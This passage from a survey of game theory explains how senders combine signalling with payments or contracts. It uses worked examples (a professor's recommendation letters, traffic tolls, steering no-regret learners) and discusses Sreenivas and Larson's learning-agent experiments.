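The receiver's reward gets extra weight because a better recommended action leaves worse alternatives. In any state, the receiver's rewards for the n actions have a fixed sum. If the recommended action is 1 point better for the receiver, the other n − 1 actions must be worse by 1/(n − 1) on average. The gap between following and disobeying therefore grows by n/(n − 1), and the sender can pay that much less or charge that much more. The weight is 2 with two actions and about 1.11 with ten.

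When the sender can pay but not charge, and the actions are independent and look identical in advance, Dughmi and colleagues find that it should use payments either fully or not at all. Without payments, the sender must put just enough weight on the receiver's reward to make its advice acceptable. If that weight is below n/(n − 1), the sender loses less by improving the advice than by paying, so it pays nothing. If the weight is higher, the sender should stop at n/(n − 1) and use payments to make the advice acceptable. The adviser with two stocks is an example of the first case. Its advice already earns 5/9, the chance that at least one stock is steady, so it has no reason to pay.

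### A sender that can pay but not charge

Without that symmetry, the sender may do best with a mixture of contract and signalling. *Paying and Persuading* (Luo, 2025) gives an example with a manager (the sender) and an employee (the receiver) who can choose one of two projects or leave the team. The manager earns 2.5 if the employee picks the manager's favourite project, 0 if the employee picks the other, and −0.5 if the employee leaves. The employee earns 1 on a project that fits, −2 on one that doesn't, and 0 by leaving. Only the manager knows which project fits, and there is a one-in-six chance that it is the manager's favourite.

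| What the manager does | Manager earns |
|---|---|
| Gives no information and pays 2 for choosing the favourite | 1/2 |
| Admits in 3/4 of all cases that the other project fits, and otherwise says nothing | 5/8 |
| Admits it in 1/2 of all cases, and otherwise says nothing and pays 1 for choosing the favourite | 3/4 |

(Luo describes the first row as payment under full disclosure, but the figure of 1/2 matches payment with no disclosure. With full disclosure, the manager would earn 5/12, because persuading the employee to take an unsuitable project would cost more than it was worth.)

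The mixture is the best the manager can do without charging the employee, but it still earns less than the manager's maximum. The manager and employee together earn at most 17/12, when the employee always takes the project that fits. The employee can earn 1/2 without any information, so the manager can earn at most 11/12. The manager could earn this much by fully disclosing the fit and charging the employee 1/2 in advance.

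Luo's formula explains the shortfall. After each message, the sender earns at most the highest total reward possible given that message, minus what the receiver could earn alone given the same message. Good information raises what the receiver could earn alone, so a sender that can't charge for the information gives away some of the surplus and may prefer to withhold some of it. In Luo's version with two meetings, the sender pays in the first only if it has already promised full information in the second.

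The option to pay can therefore reduce how much the receiver learns. *A model of Bayesian persuasion with transfers* (Li, 2017) shows that limiting payments may lead the sender to produce more information. Likewise, in the letter game at L = 0.75, a professor who can't pay for hires has to identify a third of the weak students, while one who can pay has no reason to tell the recruiter anything.

### The right to walk away

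Charging is where the model of Dughmi and colleagues stops describing a voluntary arrangement. With L = 1, their rule for two actions tells the professor to recommend only strong students, since s + 2r is 3 for hiring a strong student and −1 for hiring a weak one. The recruiter would be willing to pay 1 point for each "hire" letter, because ignoring the letter would mean missing a strong student. It would also pay 1 point for each "don't hire" letter, because the only way to disobey is to hire a weak student and lose a point. The charges come to 1 point per student, and the professor earns another 1/3 from the hires:

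1/3 + 2/3 + 1/3 = 4/3

The surplus in this game is 2/3. The other 2/3 is a loss to the recruiter, which would have earned zero by refusing all letters and hiring nobody. The model doesn't let the recruiter refuse the letters. If it hires nobody after a "don't hire" letter, it has followed the recommendation and still owes the charge. The constraints only compare obeying a letter with disobeying it, not having letters with having none.

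Dughmi and colleagues acknowledge that a receiver who gets non-binding advice would not engage. They note that charges make sense when the sender is a gatekeeper, such as a fund manager whose funds are the only ones on offer. If the sender can pay but not charge, the receiver can't end up worse off than its outside option.

The weight of 2 on the receiver's reward also depends on the receiver being unable to refuse the contract. In another example from the paper, the receiver chooses between two actions, and each action is worth 0 or 1 to each agent, with all combinations equally likely. The sender earns 9/8 if it recommends the action with the highest s + 2r and charges for the recommendation, compared with 17/16 if it uses s + r. The receiver earns 1/4 under the first rule and 5/16 under the second, both less than the 1/2 it could earn by choosing at random. If the receiver can refuse,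 the sender can earn at most 11/8 − 1/2 = 7/8, by recommending the action with the highest s + r. The sender then earns the total reward minus the fixed amount the receiver could earn by refusing, so it has no reason to put extra weight on the receiver's reward.

In *Selling Information while Being an Interested Party*, Castiglioni, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2023) let the receiver refuse the deal. The sender posts a price and a signalling policy, and the receiver decides whether to buy before getting any information. After the receiver acts, the sender may pay back some money, depending on the action. The whole deal must satisfy the participation constraint. The final payment can't go from receiver to sender, because a receiver that had already acted would leave without paying.

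Castiglioni and colleagues prove that the sender can always get its best outcome by taking the receiver's entire budget in advance as a deposit and returning money only if the receiver follows the recommendation. When receivers differ in budgets and preferences that the sender can't see, the sender does better by offering a menu of such deals, and a computer can find the best menu efficiently. If the sender must offer everyone the same deal, even finding one very close to the best is computationally hard.

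The professor gains less from charging when the recruiter's budget is limited. Suppose L = 2 and the recruiter can pay at most b per student, where b is less than 1/3. Full disclosure would then leave the recruiter with some of the surplus, so the professor takes it by also recommending a few weak students. The professor earns 1/2 + b/2. This equals the signalling payoff of 0.50 when b is 0, rises to 0.55 when b is 0.1, and reaches the full 0.67 when b is 1/3.

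### A seller that wants only the money

*The Design and Price of Information* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2018) studies a data broker that cares only about revenue and sells information at fixed prices. A buyer will pay at most what the information adds to its expected reward. If the broker knows what each buyer believes, it should sell full disclosure for that amount. A revenue-only professor would therefore sell full disclosure for 1/3 at any L of 1/2 or more. A professor who also wants students hired would do the same when L is above 1, and would earn 2/3 in total because the hires count too. The two professors offer different contracts when L is below 1. At L = 0.75, the revenue-only professor still charges the recruiter 1/3 for full disclosure, while the professor who wants students hired pays the recruiter 1/6 to hire everyone and discloses nothing.

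Bergemann and colleagues show that full disclosure is always part of the revenue-only seller's best menu. Such a seller offers partial information only to charge different buyers different prices. Suppose L = 1 and half of all recruiters believe a student has a one-in-three chance of being strong, while the other half, who have better sources of applicants, believe the chance is four in five. Without letters, the doubtful recruiters hire nobody and the confident ones hire everyone. Full disclosure is worth 1/3 to the doubtful recruiters and 1/5 to the confident ones.

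The professor could sell full disclosure to every recruiter for 1/5, but it earns more by charging 1/3 for full disclosure and offering a cheaper product, a warning about 5/7 of the weak students, for 1/7. The warning is worth exactly 1/7 to the confident recruiters, who would otherwise hire those students. It is also worth 1/7 to the doubtful recruiters, because it reassures them about the other students, so they gain nothing by switching to it. The professor then earns about 0.24 per student on average instead of 0.20.

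## Can payments replace signals, or signals replace payments?

A professor who can't commit to a letter-writing rule may still be able to commit to a payment. Suppose the recruiter loses L = 2 on a weak hire, and the professor promises to pay it 1.2 for every weak student it hires. A weak hire would then leave the professor 0.2 worse off, so the professor has no reason to praise weak students. The recruiter would still lose 0.8, so it has no reason to hire them for the compensation. Both now want the recruiter to hire only strong students, so the professor can identify them truthfully through cheap talk. Each earns 1/3 per student. The professor never has to pay, because the recruiter never hires a weak student.

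Geffner studies this setting. The agents promise payments before anyone knows the state, and somebody verifies the state after the receiver has acted. The messages sent in between are not binding.

Compensation must be more than the professor's gain of 1 and less than the recruiter's loss L, so at L = 1 no amount gives both a clear reason to avoid weak students. The professor can instead promise to burn money, which means paying it to somebody outside the game, such as a charity that neither cares about. A promise to burn 1.2 after every weak hire deters the professor without tempting the recruiter.

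### A coin toss instead of a signalling policy

The professor earns only 1/3 with honest letters, but 2/3 at L = 1 with the best committed signalling policy, which also recommends half the weak students. The professor can also earn 2/3 by making the promise random. Before each student arrives, the professor publicly commits to toss a coin. After heads, the professor must burn 1.2 if the recruiter hires a weak student, and after tails the professor burns nothing. The professor sees the result before writing the letter, but the recruiter does not.

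The professor recommends only strong students after heads and everyone after tails. The recruiter sees the letter but not the coin, so a recommended student is strong half the time, as under the best signalling policy. The recruiter is therefore willing to hire, and the professor earns 2/3 without burning anything. The coin must stay secret, because if the recruiter could see it, it would ignore every letter after tails, and the professor would earn only 1/6 on average.

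Geffner proves that in any game with finitely many states and actions, a private lottery over promises to burn money can earn the sender exactly what committed signalling would. If the sender can also pay the receiver, it can earn exactly what it would by combining committed signalling with compliance payments. The proof treats a random signalling policy as a lottery over rules that each assign one action to each state. For each rule, the sender promises to burn a large sum if the receiver takes any action other than the one the rule assigns, which gives the sender a reason to recommend that action.

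The lottery also makes the sender's problem easier to compute. With fixed promises, the sender must decide for each state whether to change its recommendation completely or not at all. Geffner shows that finding the best combination of these choices is NP-hard even with two actions. With a lottery, the sender can change a recommendation part of the time, and a fast method then finds the best lottery, which needs at most two sets of promises that differ in a single state.

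So payments can replace the sender's commitment to a signalling policy, but not its messages. Someone must verify the state and the coin toss afterwards, and the sender must be able to afford the payments it promises, which Geffner's model doesn't limit. In the letter game, fairly little needs checking because only hired students matter. The equivalence also describes the sender's best equilibrium. The recruiter could still treat every letter as uninformative, and at L = 2 the professor would then earn nothing instead of 0.50.

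### Who should promise first?

Receivers can also make promises. In another of Geffner's examples, a technician knows whether a repair would work but earns more by selling a replacement. The customer can promise a tip for a successful repair, so the receiver pays the sender. When both sides can make promises, the result depends on who goes first.

Suppose a game has two equally likely states and two actions. In each state, one action gives the sender 3 and the receiver nothing, while the other gives the receiver 2 and the sender nothing. The actions swap roles between the states. Their total payoff is highest, at 3, if the receiver always takes the sender's preferred action. If the receiver ignores the messages and always picks the same action, the sender averages 1.5 and the receiver 1, for a total of 2.5.

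If the sender promises first, the agents' combined reward can't exceed 2.5. To make the receiver always choose what the sender prefers, the sender would have to pay it some average amount T. But the receiver could ignore the messages and always take whichever of the two actions carries at least half the promised payments, earning 1 from the game plus at least T/2. T must therefore be at least 1 + T/2, so it must be at least 2. That would leave the sender with at most 1, less than the 1.5 it can get by promising nothing.

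A receiver that promises first can solve this problem by committing to burn a large sum whenever it takes its own preferred action. It can then no longer gain by ignoring the advice and collecting the payments. The sender might pay 1.2 on average and keep 1.8, for a total of 3. The receiver would have no reason to make this commitment if the sender's payments were already on offer. Geffner proves that when the receiver promises first, every finite game has an equilibrium with the highest possible total.

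Promises can also do harm. In a different game, the sender earns 4 if the receiver chooses action A and nothing if the receiver chooses B. The receiver earns 4 from A in good times, 2 from B in bad times, and otherwise nothing. Good and bad times are equally likely. Without promises, the receiver always chooses A, and their combined earnings average 6.

Now suppose both agents make promises at the same time. The sender promises to burn 5 if the receiver chooses A in bad times, and the receiver promises to burn 12. Both now prefer B in bad times, so the sender reports the state honestly and the total falls to 5. The sender's share drops from 4 to 2, but it can't gain by withdrawing its promise, because both agents would then expect the messages to become meaningless. The receiver, still facing its own penalty, would always choose B and leave the sender with nothing. The original outcome, with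 a total of 6, is also an equilibrium, so whether the promises lower the total depends on what the agents expect of each other.

| Order of promises | Highest total when the agents always disagree (3 is possible) | Lowest total when the sender always wants A (6 without promises) |
|---|---|---|
| Both at once | 2.5 | 5 or less |
| Sender first | 2.5 | 6 |
| Receiver first | 3 | 2 |

The 6 in the middle row is an example of the minimum payoff a sender can guarantee itself by paying for the best single action. Geffner shows that the sender can still guarantee this minimum if the receiver can respond with promises of its own, but not if the receiver moves first or at the same time.

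### Contracts that leave room for talk

A contract can also improve cheap talk by settling some decisions in advance. Blume, Deimen and Inoue (2020), in *Information Processing*, study a sender that hires a receiver and writes a limited number of clauses, each fixing the receiver's action for a range of states. The sender uses cheap talk in the states no clause covers. No payment depends on what the receiver does.

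We can see the effect in the standard cheap-talk model with a bias of 0.25, where talk alone conveys no information. Suppose one clause requires the receiver to choose 0.75 whenever the state is between 0.25 and 0.75. In any other state, the sender can credibly report whether the state is low or high, and the receiver responds with 0.125 or 0.875. A sender in state 0.25 wants 0.5, which is halfway between those responses, so in every lower state it prefers to report truthfully. It would have exaggerated in states just above 0.25, but the clause covers those. By direct calculation, the sender's average loss is 0.044, compared with 0.146 under babbling and 0.083 with a single clause that covers every state.

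Blume and colleagues prove that the best contracts in this model have the same pattern, with clauses separating the ranges of states that the messages describe. The sender relies on messages for nearly every state when interests are very close, and writes a contract that covers every state when they are far enough apart.

### Steering learners with shrinking payments

The agents discussed so far have worked out their best responses in advance. Learners have to find them, and several learners can get stuck in a bad equilibrium. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026) studies how little an outside sender can pay to move them to a better one. The sender can pay the players but can't charge them. The only assumption about the players is that they are no-regret learners, whose average regret shrinks towards zero over time.

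Suppose two firms each choose between an old and a new technical format. Each earns 1 if both choose the new format, 0.5 if both choose the old one, and nothing if they differ. Firms that start with the old format have no reason to switch alone. The sender offers each firm these payments:

- nothing for choosing the old format;
- a small bonus α for choosing the new format if the other firm does too;
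- 1 + α for choosing the new format if the other firm doesn't.

The new format is now better by at least α whatever the other firm does, so both firms learn to choose it. Once they have, the sender owes each firm only α and rarely has to make the large payment. The same rule can steer players to any equilibrium in which nobody randomises, as long as the game's rewards lie between 0 and 1. The rule relies on the target already being an equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium, an outside sender had to keep paying about 2 points per round.

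A learner loses at least the bonus α each time it departs from the target, so the share of rounds in which it departs is at most its average regret divided by α. A smaller bonus therefore costs less once the players have settled, but they take longer to settle. The best trade-off is to set α near the square root of the average regret. For typical learners, average regret after T rounds is about T^(−1/2), so the average payment and the share of departures both shrink like T^(−1/4).

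Zhang and colleagues prove that the total payment must still grow without limit. The firms could keep the old format for as long as it remains an equilibrium. To break that equilibrium, the sender must offer one of them more than 0.5 for switching, and the firms can respond by choosing a combination that collects the money. With a total budget of 10, they can do this at most 20 times before the money runs out. Doing so loses them some reward, but a no-regret learner's total regret may keep growing as long as it grows more slowly than the number of rounds. In the proof, the firms use the old format in all but 120 rounds, however long the game lasts. Real learners may switch much more readily, but the no-regret assumption alone doesn't guarantee this.

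Steering is slower if the sender doesn't know the best equilibrium in advance or sees less of how the players behave. In a game with several moves, the sender may see only the moves the players make, not what they would have done in other situations. It may then be able to reward the right choice only in situations that rarely arise, so those payments must be large. Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed cap on individual payments works for all such games, so their method lets the cap grow like T^(1/8), where T is the number of rounds.

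| What the sender knows | Average payment shrinks like | Extra rounds needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| The target, and the players' full strategies | T^(−1/4) | 10,000 times as many |
| The players' full strategies, but not yet the target | T^(−1/6) | 1 million times as many |
| The target, but only the moves that players make | T^(−1/8) | 100 million times as many |

These are worst-case guarantees, and the experimental results were much better. The researchers tested the method for the last row on small benchmark games, including a simplified version of poker, using a learning algorithm developed for solving poker. In most of the games, a fixed cap of 8 or less was enough to bring the players to the exact target in a finite number of rounds.

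### Why steering sometimes needs advice

Payments alone can't steer players to every equilibrium. Suppose two players each gain a point if their choices match and lose a point if they differ, while a bystander loses 10 points whenever they match. The sender wants to protect the bystander, but it can't expect the players to differ every time, because either could gain 2 points by switching. In the best equilibrium for the bystander, each player tosses a fair coin, so they match only half the time.

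Zhang and colleagues show that payments that shrink over time can't steer learners to this equilibrium. Learners may settle on matching choices unless the sender pays to prevent it, and keeping their choices different requires payments of at least 2 points per player in every round. The sender could instead design payments that leave no stable pair of choices, but those payments would also have to stay large.

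The sender can solve the problem by tossing the coins itself and privately telling each player what to choose. Following the advice is a definite strategy, even though the advice is random, and it is an equilibrium because neither player can do better by disobeying. The sender can then use the same payments as before, with a small bonus for following the advice and insurance against the other player's disobedience.

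This extends to any pattern of behaviour that the sender could produce with recommendations that nobody gains by disobeying, including committed signalling. Models of committed signalling assume that the receiver obeys, but here the receiver learns to obey. The difference matters under the professor's best rule, because a learning recruiter might stop hiring after a run of bad luck. A small payment from the professor for following each letter would make obedience strictly better, and the professor could reduce the average payment towards zero as the game went on.

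All of this requires the sender to know what the players want. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. The sender keeps adjusting its payments to make a player's total reward as low as possible, while the player tries to raise it. On average, the payments end up cancelling out the player's preferences. If a player prefers A to B by 0.3, the average payment for B is eventually 0.3 higher than for A, so the sender can infer the preference. Raising the payment for an action until players switch fails to find their preferences when they are learners, because they also respond to past payments.

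With several players, the sender also uses signals to learn about each one separately. It then steers them, and its average earnings after payments fall short of the best it could do with full knowledge by at most an amount that shrinks like T^(−1/4). Payments don't have to vanish here, and the sender keeps paying wherever the behaviour is worth more to it than it costs.

### When information backfires

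Even a well-meaning, truthful sender can do harm if it can't combine its information with payments. Suppose drivers choose between two roads, which carry shares f₁ and f₂ of the traffic. The first road takes 10 + 10f₁ minutes, plus 24 more if there has been an accident, which happens half the time. The second takes 20 + 50f₂² minutes, so it slows sharply as it fills.

Drivers who don't know whether there has been an accident expect a delay of 12 minutes. They spread out until both roads take 28 minutes on average, which puts 40 per cent of them on the second road. If a traffic service announces accidents truthfully, everyone takes the first road on clear days and needs 20 minutes. After an accident, 60 per cent switch to the second road, and both roads take 38 minutes. The announcements therefore raise the average from 28 to 29 minutes. Drivers who switch ignore the delay they cause for others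 on the second road.

A toll can correct this. Each driver pays the road operator an amount equal to the delay they cause other drivers, and the operator resets the toll after every announcement. The table shows average travel times in minutes, calculated from the example and excluding the tolls.

| | No accident reports | Truthful accident reports |
|---|---|---|
| No tolls | 28.0 | 29.0 |
| Tolls | 27.6 | 27.0 |

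Ferguson, Brown and Marden (2022), in *Avoiding Unintended Consequences*, prove the general result for any number of parallel roads. Without tolls, truthful public information can lower or raise total travel time, and in some cases it raises it however the operator divides up what it reveals. If the operator sets the best tolls for each announcement, more information never raises the expected total, because the tolls lead drivers to divide among the roads as a planner with the same information would choose, and a planner can ignore information that doesn't help. In their simulation with two roads, revealing finer detail increased the harm without tolls and the benefit with them.

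The guarantee covers drivers' travel time but not their finances, so if the operator keeps the toll revenue, drivers could arrive sooner and still be worse off. The guarantee also depends on the operator adjusting the tolls to match its announcements. Ferguson and colleagues leave tolls that can't adjust this way to future work.

### Designing information and payments together

A sender that can use both payments and signals has to choose them together, because what the receiver knows affects how much the sender must pay. *A General Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Tian, 2026) finds that the best incentives and the best disclosure generally can't be worked out separately. *Hiring for An Uncertain Task* (Castiglioni and Chen, 2024) studies how hard the joint problem is to compute when the sender knows more about the task than the receiver does, can't see the receiver's effort, and pays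 for outcomes. For example, the owner of a lost item who posts a notice decides both how much to reveal and what reward to offer.

A linear program can quickly find the best payments for a fixed information policy, or the best information policy for fixed payments. Choosing both together is harder because the sender's costs then depend on the probability of each message multiplied by the payment attached to it.

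The problem is easiest when the payment can depend on the state as well as the message, so that the receiver doesn't know exactly which payment terms apply when it acts. The sender can then treat each product of probability and payment as a single quantity, which makes the problem linear again. An algorithm can find a scheme that earns arbitrarily close to the best possible amount in a reasonable time, but a scheme that achieves that amount may not exist. The sender may gain by attaching a very large payment to a very rare message. Making the message rarer and the payment larger can keep the average payment the same while slightly improving the scheme, so there is always a better version, but at a probability of zero the message is never sent and the incentive disappears.

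Simpler contracts are harder to optimise. Suppose the sender can attach one contract to each message, but the payments can't depend directly on the state. Under committed signalling, the sender could merge any two messages that led to the same action without loss. With these contracts, merging them can lose the sender money. In an example from Castiglioni and Chen, success is worth 10 to the sender, and effort costs the receiver 5. There are two equally likely kinds of task. Effort raises the chance of success from 10 to 80 per cent in the first and from 20 to 100 per cent in the second. If the sender reveals the kind of task, it must offer a bonus of about 7.14 for the first and 6.25 for the second, and it keeps about 3.02 on average. If it sends the same message for both, it must offer 6.67 and keeps 3.00. The receiver makes the effort either way, but separate messages let the sender fit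 the bonus to the task.

The sender may therefore need more messages than there are actions, and nobody knows how many. Castiglioni and Chen prove that even getting within a certain fixed distance of the best earnings is NP-hard. The hard cases need very large payments. Capping payments makes the problem considerably easier, though still harder than with payments that depend on the state. If the sender must use the same contract whatever the message, a best scheme always exists and one message per action is enough, but finding a scheme close to the best is still computationally hard.

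Linear contracts, in which the sender pays a fixed share of its reward, avoid most of these difficulties. A computer can approximate the best linear scheme to any desired accuracy in a reasonable time, whether the share is the same for every message or varies between messages. It tries a modest number of shares and finds the best information policy to go with them.

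## What do a sender and a receiver learn when both tools are tried?

In theory, a sender that can charge for advice never earns less than one that can't, because it can set the price to zero. But two agents that learn by trial and error may not find the best price, or the best advice to go with it. Sreenivas and Larson tested this by training a sender and a receiver twice, first with signalling alone, where neither pays the other, and then with linear contracts, where the receiver pays the sender a share c of its reward.

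The sender is a bandit learner, a simple algorithm that chooses from a fixed menu of offers. Much like Condorelli and Furlan's agents, it keeps a running estimate of what each offer earns and sometimes experiments. It gives recent results more weight because the receiver is changing too.

### Learning to write letters

In the letter game, a signalling policy sets the chance that the professor recommends a strong student and the chance that the professor recommends a weak one. The first can be 0, 0.5 or 1, and the second can be any multiple of 0.05 from 0 to 1, which makes 63 policies. The professor commits to one policy for each block of 50 students, and each run has 4,000 blocks. The recruiter sees the policy and the letter, and learns whether hiring is worthwhile for each combination. The results are averages over 100 runs, with L = 1 and one in three students strong.

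| | Professor | Recruiter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best committed policy in theory | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Learned, signalling only | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Learned, recruiter pays a share | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.57 |

The professor settled on two policies, (1.0, 0.45) and (0.0, 0.55), which are the same code with the messages swapped. The second policy recommends 55 per cent of the weak students and none of the strong ones, so every strong student and 45 per cent of the weak ones get the "don't recommend" letter. Under the first policy, this same group gets the "recommend" letter. The recruiter learns to hire after whichever letter the group receives. Lin and colleagues found the same symmetry between training runs. Here the professor could even switch codes within a run without confusing the recruiter, who always knows which policy is in force.

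The learned figure of 0.45 is one step below the theoretical 0.5. This margin is sensible because a learning recruiter will often not hire when it is indifferent. If the recruiter always hired after the right letter, the professor would earn 0.63 under this policy and the recruiter 0.03.

The caution therefore accounts for only about 0.03 of the professor's shortfall. The other 0.09 comes from the agents' behaviour while they are still experimenting. The two average rewards imply that the recruiter hired about 90 per cent of strong students and 36 per cent of weak ones, compared with 100 and 45 per cent if both agents had stuck to the learned policy. *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (2023) proves that a sender facing a learning receiver can always do almost as well as in the classic model by making its advice robust to the receiver's mistakes, so a sender need not fall this far short just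 because the receiver is learning.

A larger menu made it worse. When Sreenivas and Larson let the second number move in steps of 0.02, the professor had 153 policies to choose from, including one worth 0.65, but its average reward fell to 0.45. It had to spend more of its time on bad options. (The appendix says that the professor recommended 52 to 62 per cent of weak students when it recommended all the strong ones. A recruiter would lose by hiring on those letters, so the ranges for the two codes have probably changed places.)

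Adding a price changed little. The professor gained 0.01 and the recruiter lost 0.04. Theory predicts this for L = 1, where the professor can already earn the whole surplus by signalling alone, so the experiment could hardly have shown a large benefit from contracts. The two versions may also not be fully comparable. Sreenivas and Larson give the contract version 108 offers, which fits a menu in which the chance of recommending a weak student moves in steps of 0.2 rather than 0.05. The closest acceptable policy would then be to recommend a weak student with probability 0.4, and the professor would have to recover the difference through the price.

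### Two agents on a grid

Both tools can matter more in the grid game. The 10-by-10 grid always has one apple and one diamond, and each reappears elsewhere when the receiver collects it. The receiver wants only apples. The sender's preferences vary across six angles, from 0 degrees, where it wants only apples, through 90, where it wants only diamonds, to 180, where it dislikes apples. The receiver sees either one cell in each direction, about 10 per cent of the grid on average, or five cells, about half of it.

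Each episode of the contract version goes as follows:

1. The sender offers a pair (p, c): its chance of recommending the receiver's best move, and its share of the receiver's reward. Both can be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so there are 36 possible offers.
2. The receiver accepts or refuses. If it refuses, it gets no advice and pays nothing for the whole episode.
3. If it accepts, the sender recommends a move at every step, and the receiver decides each time whether to follow it.
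4. At the end, the receiver pays its share, and both agents update their estimates.

The receiver keeps a table of how well accepting and refusing have worked for each offer, and it trains a neural network to decide when to follow a recommendation. When it doesn't follow one, it heads for the nearest apple it can see, or moves at random if it sees none. The signalling version has no price and no offer to accept, so the sender chooses only p.

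Sreenivas and Larson trained the agents for 2,000 episodes and then tested them on 100 more, with 10 runs for each condition. The table shows average scores per episode. The last column compares the two agents' combined scores.

| Receiver sees | Angle | Sender, signalling | Sender, contracts | Receiver, signalling | Receiver, contracts | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cell | 0° | 53.72 | 78.49 | 53.72 | 6.31 | −22.64 |
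| 1 cell | 45° | 49.54 | 69.26 | 33.24 | 5.52 | −8.00 |
| 1 cell | 90° | 47.67 | 34.78 | −6.26 | −3.42 | −10.05 |
| 1 cell | 180° | −35.38 | −33.91 | −6.22 | −8.37 | −0.68 |
| 5 cells | 0° | 53.67 | 80.95 | 53.67 | 20.13 | −6.26 |
| 5 cells | 45° | 32.20 | 56.67 | 46.59 | 20.78 | −1.34 |
| 5 cells | 90° | −3.42 | 6.47 | 35.34 | 20.15 | −5.30 |
| 5 cells | 180° | −74.83 | −55.03 | 31.83 | 11.26 | −0.77 |

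The scores are consistent with 500-step episodes in which both agents lose 0.05 points for every step without a pick-up. Some calculations below assume this.

### Why a nearly blind receiver takes selfish advice

When the receiver could see only one cell, senders mostly chose p = 0, a choice that made every recommendation serve the sender. At 90 degrees, the sender led the receiver from diamond to diamond, although diamonds were worth nothing to the receiver. The receiver still followed because it scored −6.26 with this advice, compared with −20.81 when it wandered at random on its own.

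Obeying the sender explains only part of this improvement. At 0 degrees, where both agents wanted apples, the receiver collected about 75 apples and ran over about 4 diamonds by accident. A receiver that followed every recommendation to fetch diamonds should therefore collect about 75 diamonds and 4 apples, for a reward of about −17, which is still slightly better than acting alone. But the receivers at 90 degrees collected nearly 15 apples and 69 diamonds. They had probably learned to let the sender direct them around the grid, but to turn aside for any apple that appeared next to them.

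The results at 180 degrees are almost identical, with about 15 apples and 68 diamonds, even though the sender gets no reward for a diamond. Apples give it negative reward, while a trip to a diamond saves both agents the 0.05 penalty for one step.

### Why a well-sighted receiver beats the formula

The formula for p_min assumes that a receiver must take all the advice or none. If that were true of a receiver that sees five cells, the sender would offer just enough honesty to match the receiver's outside option of 11.69. In tests after training, these receivers earned about three times that, even with senders whose interests were opposed to theirs (35.34 at 90 degrees and 31.83 at 180).

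Greater honesty from senders can't fully explain this, because senders raised p in response to better eyesight only at angles below 90 degrees. The receiver gains by choosing when to listen. If it sees an apple, it can ignore the recommendation and take the apple. If it sees none, it would otherwise move at random. Walking towards a diamond instead takes it to new parts of the grid, where it may see an apple on the way. The receiver can drop bad advice at any step, so such advice does little harm, and some of it is useful.

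In the model from Bernasconi and colleagues, if the receiver disobeys once, the sender stops giving recommendations for the rest of the game, and the receiver has to rely on what it can see for itself. It must therefore weigh one visible apple against all the advice it would lose. Sreenivas and Larson's sender keeps advising whatever the receiver does, so the receiver can disobey without penalty.

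At 180 degrees, giving free advice leaves the sender worse off than saying nothing would. A well-sighted receiver that scores 11.69 alone collects about 35 apples, which would leave the sender with about −58. With free advice, the receiver collected 53 apples and the sender scored −74.83. For a nearly blind receiver, the same calculation gives the sender about −29 with silence, compared with −35.38 with free advice. The signalling version doesn't let the sender stay silent, so it has to keep helping an opponent.

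A single number p also prevents the sender from adapting its advice to what the receiver can see. The sender sees the whole grid, so it knows which cells are in the receiver's view. Vurankaya and Topcu's sender, by contrast, has to infer what the receiver has learned elsewhere from the receiver's actions. With a richer policy, this sender could recommend the apple whenever the receiver can see one, since the receiver would take it anyway, and save the selfish advice for when the receiver can't see any. That would probably have worked better against receivers with good sight.

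### Do contracts help the sender?

Contracts usually raise the sender's score when the two agents' interests are fairly close. With a well-sighted receiver, contracts raised the sender's average score at all six angles, by 10 to 28 points. With a nearly blind receiver, they raised it by 20 to 33 points at 0, 30 and 45 degrees. At 60 degrees the gain was only 1.1 points, well within the noise, and at 90 degrees the sender's score fell from 47.67 to 34.78.

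That fall shouldn't happen to a sender that has learned well. The sender can still offer the contract with p = 0 at a price of zero, which earned it 47.67 in the signalling version. The receiver has no reason to refuse this contract, because it can accept and still ignore any recommendation it dislikes.

We can see what went wrong by calculating what the sender would earn if it sold full disclosure for 80 per cent of the receiver's reward and the receiver always accepted and followed the advice. These figures are for a receiver that sees one cell.

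| Angle | Free advice (learned) | Full disclosure for 80% (calculated) | Contracts (learned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 53.7 | 96.7 | 78.5 |
| 30° | 50.3 | 88.6 | 83.1 |
| 45° | 49.5 | 77.5 | 69.3 |
| 60° | 49.4 | 62.7 | 50.5 |
| 90° | 47.7 | 25.8 | 34.8 |

Up to 60 degrees, the sender does much better by selling honest advice than by giving away selfish advice. At 90 degrees it does much worse, as the threshold ĉ of about 1.1 implies, because no share can compensate a diamond-seeker for giving up its diamonds. The learned score of 34.8 is between the two strategies' scores, and different runs seem to have ended up with different strategies. The number of diamonds collected had a mean of 49 and a standard deviation of 17, compared with a mean of 69 and a standard deviation of about 2 under signalling.

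The pick-up counts also show that, at 90 degrees, the sender gave up about 19.7 points of its own grid reward per episode in exchange for about 6.8 points in payments from the receiver.

At 180 degrees with a nearly blind receiver, senders mostly went back to selfish advice at a price of zero. This advice still had some value, since the receiver scored −8.37 with it and −20.81 without it. That contradicts Sreenivas and Larson's explanation that the price is zero because the receiver learns that the advice has no value. A better explanation is that a sender who gets a share of a negative reward takes on part of the loss. If the receiver scores −6 and the contract gives the sender 20 per cent, the sender has to cover 1.2 points of the receiver's loss. A linear contract therefore can't charge for advice that reduces the receiver's loss but leaves its reward negative.

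The contract was much more useful at 180 degrees when the receiver could see well. The receiver then had a positive reward to share, and it transferred about 22 points per episode to the sender. It kept 11.26, almost exactly its outside option. The sender's score rose by about 20 points to −55.03, only slightly better than the score of about −58 it would have earned by staying silent.

### Where the missing reward went

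Contracts let the sender extract surplus from the receiver, as Sreenivas and Larson say, but some of what the receiver loses doesn't reach the sender. At 0 degrees with a nearly blind receiver, contracts lowered the receiver's score by 47 points and raised the sender's by only 25. The agents' combined score was lower with contracts than without in all 12 conditions of the main experiment, including those at 30 and 60 degrees.

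The two conditions at 180 degrees provide little evidence about this, because one agent's gain from an apple is the other's loss, so the total reward can barely change. The other ten conditions are more informative. A payment only moves reward from the receiver to the sender, so a lower total means the receiver collected fewer valuable objects.

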